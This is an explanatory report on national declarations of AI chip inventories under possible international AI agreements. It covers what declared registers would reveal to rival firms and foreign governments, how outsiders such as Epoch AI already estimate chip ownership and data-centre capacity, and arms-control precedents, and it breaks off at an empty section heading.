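# Protecting commercially sensitive information in national compute declarations

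## What is a national compute declaration, and who might misuse it?

A national compute declaration is a statement that one state makes to others about the AI chips on its territory. AI chips are processors designed mainly to train or run AI models, and include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processors (TPUs). If a state has promised to keep its computing capacity within a limit, the other parties to the agreement need to know how much it has, and the declaration gives them a figure to check. The declaration is based on an inventory, which lists the number, type, location and owner of the chips. The state may hand over the whole inventory, only a total, or a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the inventory's contents now and lets the state reveal them later.

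Private firms, called operators, own most of the chips. The host state makes the declaration on their behalf, and a foreign state or international body, called the verifier, checks it. Operators have reason to worry, because a competitor can use the same figures that reassure a verifier to learn how large a firm is, whom it serves and where it plans to grow.

### Why an agreement on AI might count chips

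An agreement could in principle set rules on what AI systems are able to do, but such rules are hard to check. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, nobody can yet examine a model's inner workings reliably enough to satisfy another party. The panel considers computing power, or compute, one of the most promising alternatives for five reasons. First, the most capable models need it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large quantities of compute are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Third, states can restrict access to chips more easily than to files, which anyone can copy. Fourth, computing capacity can be measured. Fifth, a few companies dominate production, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

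*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that accounting for chips would intrude less on other activities than accounting for the other things AI development needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up very little physical space.

Inspectors could look for data centres instead of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on this, because many small sites can now work together on one training run and a secret site may be hard to find. They would first establish where existing chips are, for example from owners' reports and physical visits, and then monitor them with cameras or on-chip security features. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight proposals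 for AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven. Their own scheme would bring new chips under control by tracking them from the factory onwards, and most existing chips through the declarations that states make when they join.

The approach may become less effective over time. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, an inventory will have to cover smaller collections of chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced AI for a period while others prepare defences.

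### What a declaration would contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Its text, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the most advanced AI development. Article V deals with chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would find every cluster above a set size, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. For all the AI chips in these clusters the register gives:

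- location
- type
- quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- interconnects, the links that let chips work together as one machine.

States would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, which holds the register. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. The required fields do not include the owner's name, though the location will often reveal it.

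The size threshold is 16 H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. To compare chips that work at different precisions, they multiply speed by the number of bits, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with twice that score counts as 2 H100e. The unit ignores memory, which the drafters judge less important than speed, but they count memory separately when deciding whether a cluster is large enough to declare. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the threshold.

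In Baker and colleagues' framework, organisations with large amounts of compute, chiefly AI companies and cloud providers, report in confidence which large clusters they own and what they do with them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, so a university with a hundred H100s would appear in the MIRI register but not in this one. The reports could take the form of a registry of individual chips. Baker and colleagues don't think this is strictly necessary, but say it makes verification easier.

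Reports on how compute is used are much more detailed than reports on who owns it. They would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, and Baker and colleagues insist on technology that lets a verifier test this material without taking it away. They consider ownership data less sensitive but add that the same technology could protect it too. More recently, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between, for example, AI research, safety research and outside customers, with independent auditors checking the reports. That still requires someone to know what compute exists, since a firm could do prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. A national compute declaration provides that knowledge by listing the chips, while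 other arrangements cover how they are used.

### No such declaration is in force

As of December 2026, no international compute declaration is in force. The United States and China have taken more modest steps. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). When their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Pax Silica declaration by the United States and nine partners is a different kind of declaration, which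 provides for working groups on protecting AI supply chains (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

Interest in the tools is still growing. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter, to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes that letter as its starting point. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat verification as something for the two countries to prepare, and say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The MIRI drafters concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

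States have long exchanged declarations of other kinds. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave one another lists of their capital ships and each ship's tonnage, and under the START I treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic arms. Those ships and missiles belonged to the states that declared them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for private property. The United States applied it to its own companies through a 1998 act and its regulations. A compute declaration would probably need a similar domestic law requiring operators to report.

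### A country with five operators

In a hypothetical country, five operators, A to E, own all the AI chips. An agreement caps the country's total computing capacity at 1,200,000 H100e.

| Operator | Capacity (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 500,000 | 50% |
| B | 250,000 | 25% |
| C | 150,000 | 15% |
| D | 70,000 | 7% |
| E | 30,000 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The country is within the cap, with 200,000 H100e to spare. Its government wants to show this to the verifier, but each of the five firms wants to keep its own row private.

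### Correct and complete

A verifier has to establish that a declaration is both correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Both terms are standard in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its comprehensive agreements, it has "the right and the obligation" to verify both correctness and completeness, according to a report on its methods (IAEA, 2013). Completeness became a greater concern after inspectors uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. In 1995, the agency's board reaffirmed that the agreements should serve to verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021).

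Suppose operator B has 250,000 H100e but the declaration lists 200,000. The declaration is incorrect, and an inspector can discover the error by visiting B's sites and counting. Now suppose all five rows are accurate, but a sixth operator runs a data centre that isn't declared. Every visit to a listed site will confirm the list, yet the declaration is still false because it is incomplete. To find the missing data centre, the inspector has to search places that aren't on the list. In the nuclear case, the IAEA has acknowledged that no one can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of co-operation from the state.

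A country can submit an incomplete declaration and still be under its cap. If it declares 1,000,000 H100e and the hidden site holds 150,000, the true total is 1,150,000, and the country has lied about its inventory but stayed within its limit. If the site holds 250,000, the true total is 1,250,000, and the country has also exceeded the cap. The search therefore has to be more thorough when the declared total is close to the cap, because a smaller omission could hide a breach.

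### From whom the data may need protection

Rival firms are the most obvious threat. A competitor of operator D could use D's figures to judge whether D can take on a large customer, or to bid before D does for the power and land D will need. The harm to D is much the same whether the competitor is domestic or foreign.

Foreign governments are harder to deal with, because one of them may be the verifier. Operator A may most want to hide the list from the government that its own state needs to convince. A foreign government could pass the figures to companies it favours or use them to aim its export controls. It could also keep them as a list of targets in case of war, a risk that Baker and colleagues mention but consider manageable. The UN panel describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it finds most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic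 information.

An operator may also distrust its own government. The host state normally has to collect the inventory to declare it, and can then use it to tax or regulate operators or to favour one domestic firm over another. Scher and colleagues discuss a stronger measure, in which the US government could take private property for public purposes, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored facilities. A complete list of who holds which chips would make that easier. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power.

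Publishing a declaration gives the data to the public and to every other audience. Investors could trade on a firm's quarterly additions, and thieves or saboteurs could look up addresses. Openness also has a benefit, since local residents or journalists who know of a large site could notice if the declaration omits it.

Measures that protect information from one audience can fail to protect it from another. The United States and the Soviet Union classified the coordinates and site diagrams they exchanged under START I, so the public couldn't see them but each government could read the other's list. That was enough for missiles, but a secret exchange of chip data between governments would still expose operator A to a foreign state that has its own AI companies to promote.

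### The conflict between checking and secrecy

A more detailed declaration is easier to check but reveals more about individual firms. If the example country declares only "1,000,000 H100e", it reveals little about any single firm, but the verifier doesn't know where to send inspectors. A breakdown by operator lets the verifier compare each operator's figure with sales records and company accounts. A breakdown by site lets inspectors visit and count the chips. Serial numbers let an inspector who finds a chip anywhere in the country check whether it was declared. A declaration with all of this detail would show the verifier which operators hold the country's AI chips and where, and updates every 90 days would show how each firm is growing.

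Conflicts of this kind have narrowed agreements before. An article in War on the Rocks describes how negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban failed. The treaty that followed in 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification. According to the article, compute monitoring is the most straightforward limit on advanced AI to verify, because data centres and their power sources are visible. That visibility makes large sites easier to find, but it does not settle how much their owners must disclose about them.

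Four protections could ease the conflict. The state can publish only totals, so that others see the 1,000,000 but none of the five rows. It can give the full inventory to a custodian, a body that all sides trust to hold the list and release only agreed facts about it. It can seal the inventory with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the data without revealing them. The state can later open the commitment, in whole or in part, to show what the data were. Or it can use cryptography to prove facts about the inventory, such as that the five rows add up to less than 1,200,000, without showing the verifier the rows.

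## What could a rival or a foreign government learn from a declared inventory?

Suppose that operator D, which owns 7% of the capacity in the five-operator country, has two sites. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, its entries in the register might look like this:

| Site | Chip | Quantity | H100e per chip | Capacity (H100e) | Fast network between servers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
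| North | Nvidia H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | No |
| South | Newer Nvidia chip | 20,000 | 2.5 | 50,000 | Yes |

A rival can work out D's size, its approximate costs, its dependence on one supplier and the kind of work each site can do.

### Chips and networks

Multiplying quantity by capacity per chip gives D's total of 70,000 H100e. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the chips at the northern site would cost roughly $625 million. Someone who knew only the total would have to value all 70,000 H100e at the H100's price and would probably overestimate the cost, because newer chips usually deliver more computing per dollar. A rival who also knows the chip types can make a much better guess at what D must charge to recover its investment.

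Chip types also show how old the equipment is. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it continually replaces older components and that its results could suffer if it misjudges how long its GPUs will remain useful. D's rivals could estimate how long D's chips will remain useful. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so rivals would expect D to replace the northern chips fairly soon or rent them out more cheaply.

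The interconnects show whether a site can train large models, because training one requires fast links between thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The draft treaty treats servers as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, D's southern site could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, in about a day. Large clusters rarely run that efficiently, but a rival would still conclude that D, or a customer of D, can train advanced models in the south. The northern site looks better suited to running finished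 models for users, though this is less certain because developers can now spread a training run over several sites.

### Location and power

Location and quantity together show how much electricity D needs and from which grid. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.74 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, so D's southern site would need about 55 megawatts. If the local grid has little power to spare, a rival can tell that D will soon have to look elsewhere, and can bid for the most likely sites first.

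A declared address reveals more when the site is small, because small sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A major foreign government may therefore already know about both of D's sites, though a rival firm may not.

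### Updates and transfer notices

When states update the register every 90 days, anyone who holds two versions can compare them to see how much each site has grown. Even a few figures can show a trend. OpenAI's disclosures show that its power roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. CoreWeave ended 2025 with more than 850 megawatts in use and contracts for 3.1 gigawatts, according to w.media's *CoreWeave’s AI-focused strategy drives record US$ 5 billion revenue* (2026). Its competitors can see that it plans to more than triple in size. These companies chose to release totals at times that suited them, whereas a register would give the figures for every site on a fixed schedule.

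The notices that states must give 14 days before moving chips would reveal D's plans. If D reports that it is sending 10,000 chips to a town where it has no data centre, its rivals learn about the new site before it opens. For shipments abroad, both states must also agree on routing, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body. Those details would be useful to thieves, since 1,000 H100s were worth about $31 million in 2025. The treaty also requires a certificate for each chip that an operator destroys, and a series of certificates would show how quickly D's chips fail or go out of use.

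### Customers

The draft treaty doesn't require operators to name their customers. A verifier might still want the names, because a list of chip owners wouldn't show how much computing some leading AI developers control. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI.

Customer data can be very sensitive for companies that rent out chips. When CoreWeave filed to go public, it disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue and an unnamed customer another 15% (Fortune, 2025). In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave warns that its large customers could build their own infrastructure or move to a competitor, and that lower demand from them would harm its business. Among these customers, the report names OpenAI, which has committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion through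 May 2031, and Meta, which initially committed up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031.

CoreWeave has since become less dependent on any one customer. No customer accounts for more than 35% of its contracted revenue not yet earned, compared with 85% at the start of 2025, according to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*. In the quarter to September 2026, its largest customer provided 30% of revenue, and the largest customer of Nebius, another cloud company, provided 33%. Sean (2026) notes in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that the filings identify these customers by letter, not by name.

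An inventory could help someone identify customers that a company's filings leave unnamed. Suppose a filing attributes 30% of revenue to "Customer A", and the inventory shows that one site holds 30% of the company's chips. Customer A may well be the tenant of that site, and a local news report might name the tenant. If the inventory listed tenants, rivals could identify customers without guessing and would also learn how many chips each one rents. Private companies would lose the most, because they don't have to publish such filings.

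### Serial numbers

Serial numbers help an inspector, but if they are consecutive, a few of them are enough to estimate how many chips exist.

Suppose an operator labels its chips 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an inspector sees four of them, numbered 1,700, 4,200, 7,600 and 10,000. The operator must have at least 10,000 chips. It probably has more, since the inspector is unlikely to have seen the last one. The inspector can estimate how many more from the gaps between the numbers. There are 1,699 unseen numbers below the lowest label, and 2,499, 3,399 and 2,399 between the labels, so the average gap is 2,499. If there is a gap of the same size above the highest label, the total is 12,499.

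In general, if *m* is the highest of *k* observed numbers, there are *m* − *k* unseen numbers below it. The average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1, so the estimated total is:

*m* + *m*/*k* − 1 = 10,000 + 10,000/4 − 1 = 12,499

Four numbers give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 10,000 to about 21,100. With 100 numbers, the interval would extend only about 3% above the highest one. The method assumes that the inspector is equally likely to see any chip, so the estimate can be far off if all the observed chips came from one delivery.

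A chip maker could be exposed in the same way, even though it declares nothing. If it numbers its products consecutively, anyone who saw a register with thousands of serial numbers could estimate its total production quite precisely and tell roughly when each operator bought its chips. Even if the inventory is sealed, a state that opens four entries for an inspector may give away the approximate length of the whole list.

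This kind of analysis became known through its use in the Second World War. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment, starting with tyres and moving on to tanks. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, later compared the estimates of monthly tank production with German records:

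| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied intelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for the first month, 10% too low for the second and 4% too low for the third. The other intelligence estimates were more than four times the actual figure in all three months.

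The analysts needed more than the formula to estimate tank production, although Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* presents the estimates as a direct use of it. Each tank maker had its own blocks of numbers and didn't always use them up, so the analysts had to estimate how many numbers in each block corresponded to real tanks. The formula fits better with their study of the wheels of two Panther tanks, whose rubber tyres carried the numbers of the moulds that had shaped them. For one tyre maker, the highest of about 20 mould numbers was 77, which gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. From the moulds of all the makers and the experience of British manufacturers, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

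The markings also revealed information about individual companies. The analysts estimated that the three main Panther makers had 40%, 29% and 28% of production in 1944, and the actual shares were 35%, 31% and 31%. Germany had replaced the makers' names with three-letter codes to hide their identities, but the codes failed because other details stayed the same, such as the style of the nameplates and the stamps of the army's inspectors. A compute declaration that replaced operators' names with codes would have the same weakness if the chip types and locations still pointed to the owner.

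The method sometimes produced large errors. The analysts underestimated 1942 assault gun production by 71%, mainly because field teams had failed to record the guns' markings. They also estimated that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably made no more than 6,000. They had counted components, but a shortage of sheet metal was delaying final assembly. Chip serial numbers could mislead analysts in a similar way, since a chip that has left the factory may still lack a building or a power connection.

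Random identifiers remove the leak. If the operator picks each identifier at random from a range far larger than the number of chips, the highest one shows only how large the range is. The operator keeps a private table that matches identifiers to chips, so an inspector can still ask for a particular entry. Alternatively, the operator can combine each serial number with a secret random value and put the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. If the operator left out the secret value, anyone could hash every plausible serial number and look for matches. Neither method hides the number of entries, so anyone who sees a list of 70,000 random identifiers can still tell that there are 70,000 chips.

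### Commercial harm

Because no compute declaration is in force, most of the commercial harms are inferred from what companies would have an incentive to do.

A rival could time its prices and orders to hurt D. If a transfer notice shows that 10,000 chips will arrive at the southern site in two weeks, the rival could offer D's likely customers a discount for signing long contracts now. It could also order scarce electrical equipment before D does. CoreWeave's annual report suggests how much this might matter. The company lists shortages of GPUs, power units and switchboards as risks, and warns that delays in providing capacity could damage its customer relationships.

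A supplier could use the register to raise its prices. Nvidia already knows how many chips it has sold to D, but it may not know what D has bought from others. The register would show that D has bought only from Nvidia and would find it hard to switch quickly, so D could no longer bargain by hinting at a large order from a competitor. The owner of the land next to D's southern site, or the utility that supplies the site, could also use the register to charge D more.

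The largest operators could also use the data to limit competition. A, B and C own 90% of the capacity in the example country. If all three expanded slowly, the price of renting chips would stay high, but each could profit by secretly building faster than the other two. Quarterly figures for every site would make that hard to hide, so the three firms could all keep expanding slowly without discussing it. This is one reason competition law restricts the exchange of such data. Customers and smaller developers would pay the higher prices, so a government can't rely on the large operators to object.

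### Export controls, espionage and military strikes

A foreign government could use the register to design export controls. It would see which chips the country depends on, how many are getting old and how far domestic chips have replaced imports, and could then restrict the products hardest to replace. It might also find chips that its existing controls were supposed to keep out, so a state whose companies hold smuggled chips would have a reason to leave them out of its declaration. These are inferences about how governments would act, but the verifier may well be the government that sets the controls.

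Entries that list both interconnects and tenants would be the most useful to spies, because they would show which building probably holds a particular developer's most valuable models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects that companies may oppose verification for fear of exposing their data and software to spies and saboteurs.

Military attacks on data centres have already happened. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The attacks disrupted banking and payments. In September, AWS said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate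 UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the Iranian news agency Tasnim had also listed about 30 locations linked to US technology companies as possible targets.

Iran found these buildings without a compute declaration, but it probably didn't know who was using them. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli military relied on the data centres it hit, and notes that large cloud companies don't publish client lists or disclose where they store data. Yet Iran's Revolutionary Guards cared what the companies did and for whom. They justified their threats by claiming that US technology companies had helped to track and kill Iranian leaders, Quartz reported. A list of tenants would help an attacker choose the sites that matter most to an enemy's armed forces. It might also protect other sites, because the laws of war forbid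 attacks on purely civilian data centres, and attackers currently can't tell which those are.

Scher and colleagues see some benefit in making data centres more vulnerable. If a state's chips are in a few known places, other states can disable them when it breaks the agreement, and the threat may deter it from doing so. Baker thinks concerns about location are manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and also points to the US-Soviet exchange of weapon locations. These are good precedents for giving addresses to another government in confidence, but weaker ones for publishing the addresses or naming the tenants, because a commercial data centre may serve many customers who never agreed to become part of an arms control agreement.

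## How much of this can outsiders already work out?

A declaration harms an operator only if it reveals something new to a rival or a foreign government. Large operators already reveal a lot through their published accounts, permit applications and buildings, which anyone can see in satellite images. Epoch AI combines this evidence into public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, who uses them and where the largest sites are.

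### Owners

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first divides each maker's AI chip revenue by the average chip price. A maker that earned $30 billion from chips averaging $30,000 would have sold about a million. Google and Amazon kept nearly all the chips they designed up to the end of 2025, so those are easy to assign to an owner. Nvidia's are harder because it sells to many customers and doesn't publish a list of them.

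Nvidia discloses how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Between mid-2024 and January 2026, it usually put the share at about half, but the group of customers it counted varied. "Large cloud service providers" apparently meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, while "hyperscalers" also included Meta. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, or 56%, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026).

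Epoch AI divides that revenue between the customers using estimates from financial and industry analysts. Estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia suggest that Meta provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of that total, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was 9.5%/0.88, or about 11%.

Epoch AI then checks the split against capital spending, which companies report without saying how much goes on chips. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia products would have made up less of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. That seems unlikely for a company that was rapidly building AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. A more direct model of Meta's spending still gave about 11%. The check is too imprecise to settle a difference of two percentage points, though it can reveal a large error.

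The final step corrects for discounts. If the largest customers account for a share *h* of sales and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, so the figure isn't precise to the percentage point. Google alone owned around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

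Outsiders can more easily estimate a company's compute when it publishes more about itself. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that it had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of the year. At typical rental prices, a fleet that grew to this size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

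### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so sales figures are of little use for estimating how many they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on electrical power instead. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 by dividing the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts among the types of chip Nvidia had been selling, allowing a few months between sale and installation. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gave 384,000 H100e and the spending method gave 506,000.

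The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt power figure comes from a leaked memo for investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. The memo is also evidence that AI companies already try to work out one another's capacity.

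Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 come with 90% ranges:

| Company and measure | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google, own-design chips (TPUs) owned | almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million |
| CoreWeave, chips owned | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |
| OpenAI, capacity used | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind, capacity used | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
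| Anthropic, capacity used | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, capacity used | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, capacity used | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity have the widest ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because Epoch doesn't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, other products and outside customers. Competitors would learn a lot from exact figures, because at present they can't be sure whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more capacity.

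Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Outsiders know much less about who uses the rest.

### Sites

Epoch AI also studies individual data centres, which it finds through news reports, company announcements and its own searches of satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

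Outsiders can work out roughly how much power the chips draw from the cooling units, because almost all of that power turns into heat. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Epoch AI estimated from the fans' diameter that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Outsiders can then subtract the heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power of the computing equipment, and divide that by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips.

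US operators also normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and any planned buildings. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Satellite images usually can't show which chips a data centre contains. Unless a company has disclosed this, Epoch AI assumes that a site holds whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened, so any error in the ownership estimates carries over to the site estimates. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For operator D's southern site, which has 50,000 H100e, an error of that size would produce an estimate as low as 36,000 or as high as 70,000, even if the chip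 type were known.

Rivals can also follow a site's growth without a declaration. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. From the blur of the cooling fans and the cars parked outside, Epoch AI judged that one building was running. It expected another to open in December 2026 because a local government notice had announced an official step towards completion. It estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and projected 141,000 by early 2028. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects growth from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028.

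Companies can buy more detailed information than Epoch AI publishes. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model that also uses satellite images, and businesses use it to make forecasts and track construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Governments also have spies and better satellites.

### Gaps in the estimates

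Outsiders rely on a few analysts to estimate how Nvidia's sales are split among its largest customers, and the analysts' published estimates mostly cover 2024. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Amazon and about 9% to Google, but acknowledges that the balance between them may have changed. It has only one analyst's estimate of Oracle's purchases in 2024.

Outsiders can work out little about what smaller owners hold. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia computing capacity belongs to owners other than the five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of that share. These owners include dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses.

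Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies' capacity only as a group, at just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to this group and assumes that Huawei sold everything it made. Outsiders already have estimates for the largest American firms, so a Chinese declaration that listed each operator would reveal far more than an American one. This could make the same reporting rule harder for China to accept.

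Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operational. Others were with server manufacturers or waiting for a building or a power connection. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e include about 71,000 that it had probably bought but not yet switched on. If an inventory listed these chips, rivals would know how much new capacity was about to reach the market.

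The site data also have gaps. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible cooling fans. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

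Small sites may become even harder to spot as chips become more efficient, because the same amount of computing will need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which could house part of a distributed AI cluster.

For a national declaration, the most important gap in public estimates may be the location of chips. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by company, but American companies often build data centres abroad, so adding up the companies based in a country doesn't give the number of chips on its territory. The site database is too incomplete to provide that number either, so other states would learn something new even from a bare national total.

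### The argument from arms control

Baker and colleagues consider ownership data less sensitive than usage data. Anyone who obtained model weights or algorithms could profit from them directly, they argue, whereas a list of data centres is less directly useful to a competitor. They add that states could reduce the risk of military attacks on data centres by physically shielding them and deterring attackers.

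The US-Soviet exchange of weapon locations has been cited as a precedent for compute declarations. Baker describes how the two countries at first checked arms limits with only satellites, and presumably spies. By the time they exchanged locations, each side had been watching the other from above for years, so the lists probably revealed less than they would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to the largest AI data centres, which satellites can already find.

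This argument doesn't extend to the rest of the inventory. Ownership data can be less sensitive than model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and still be quite sensitive. A missile base also has no customers or competitors, so the precedent offers little guidance on chip types, small operators or future deliveries.

### Secrecy at the local level

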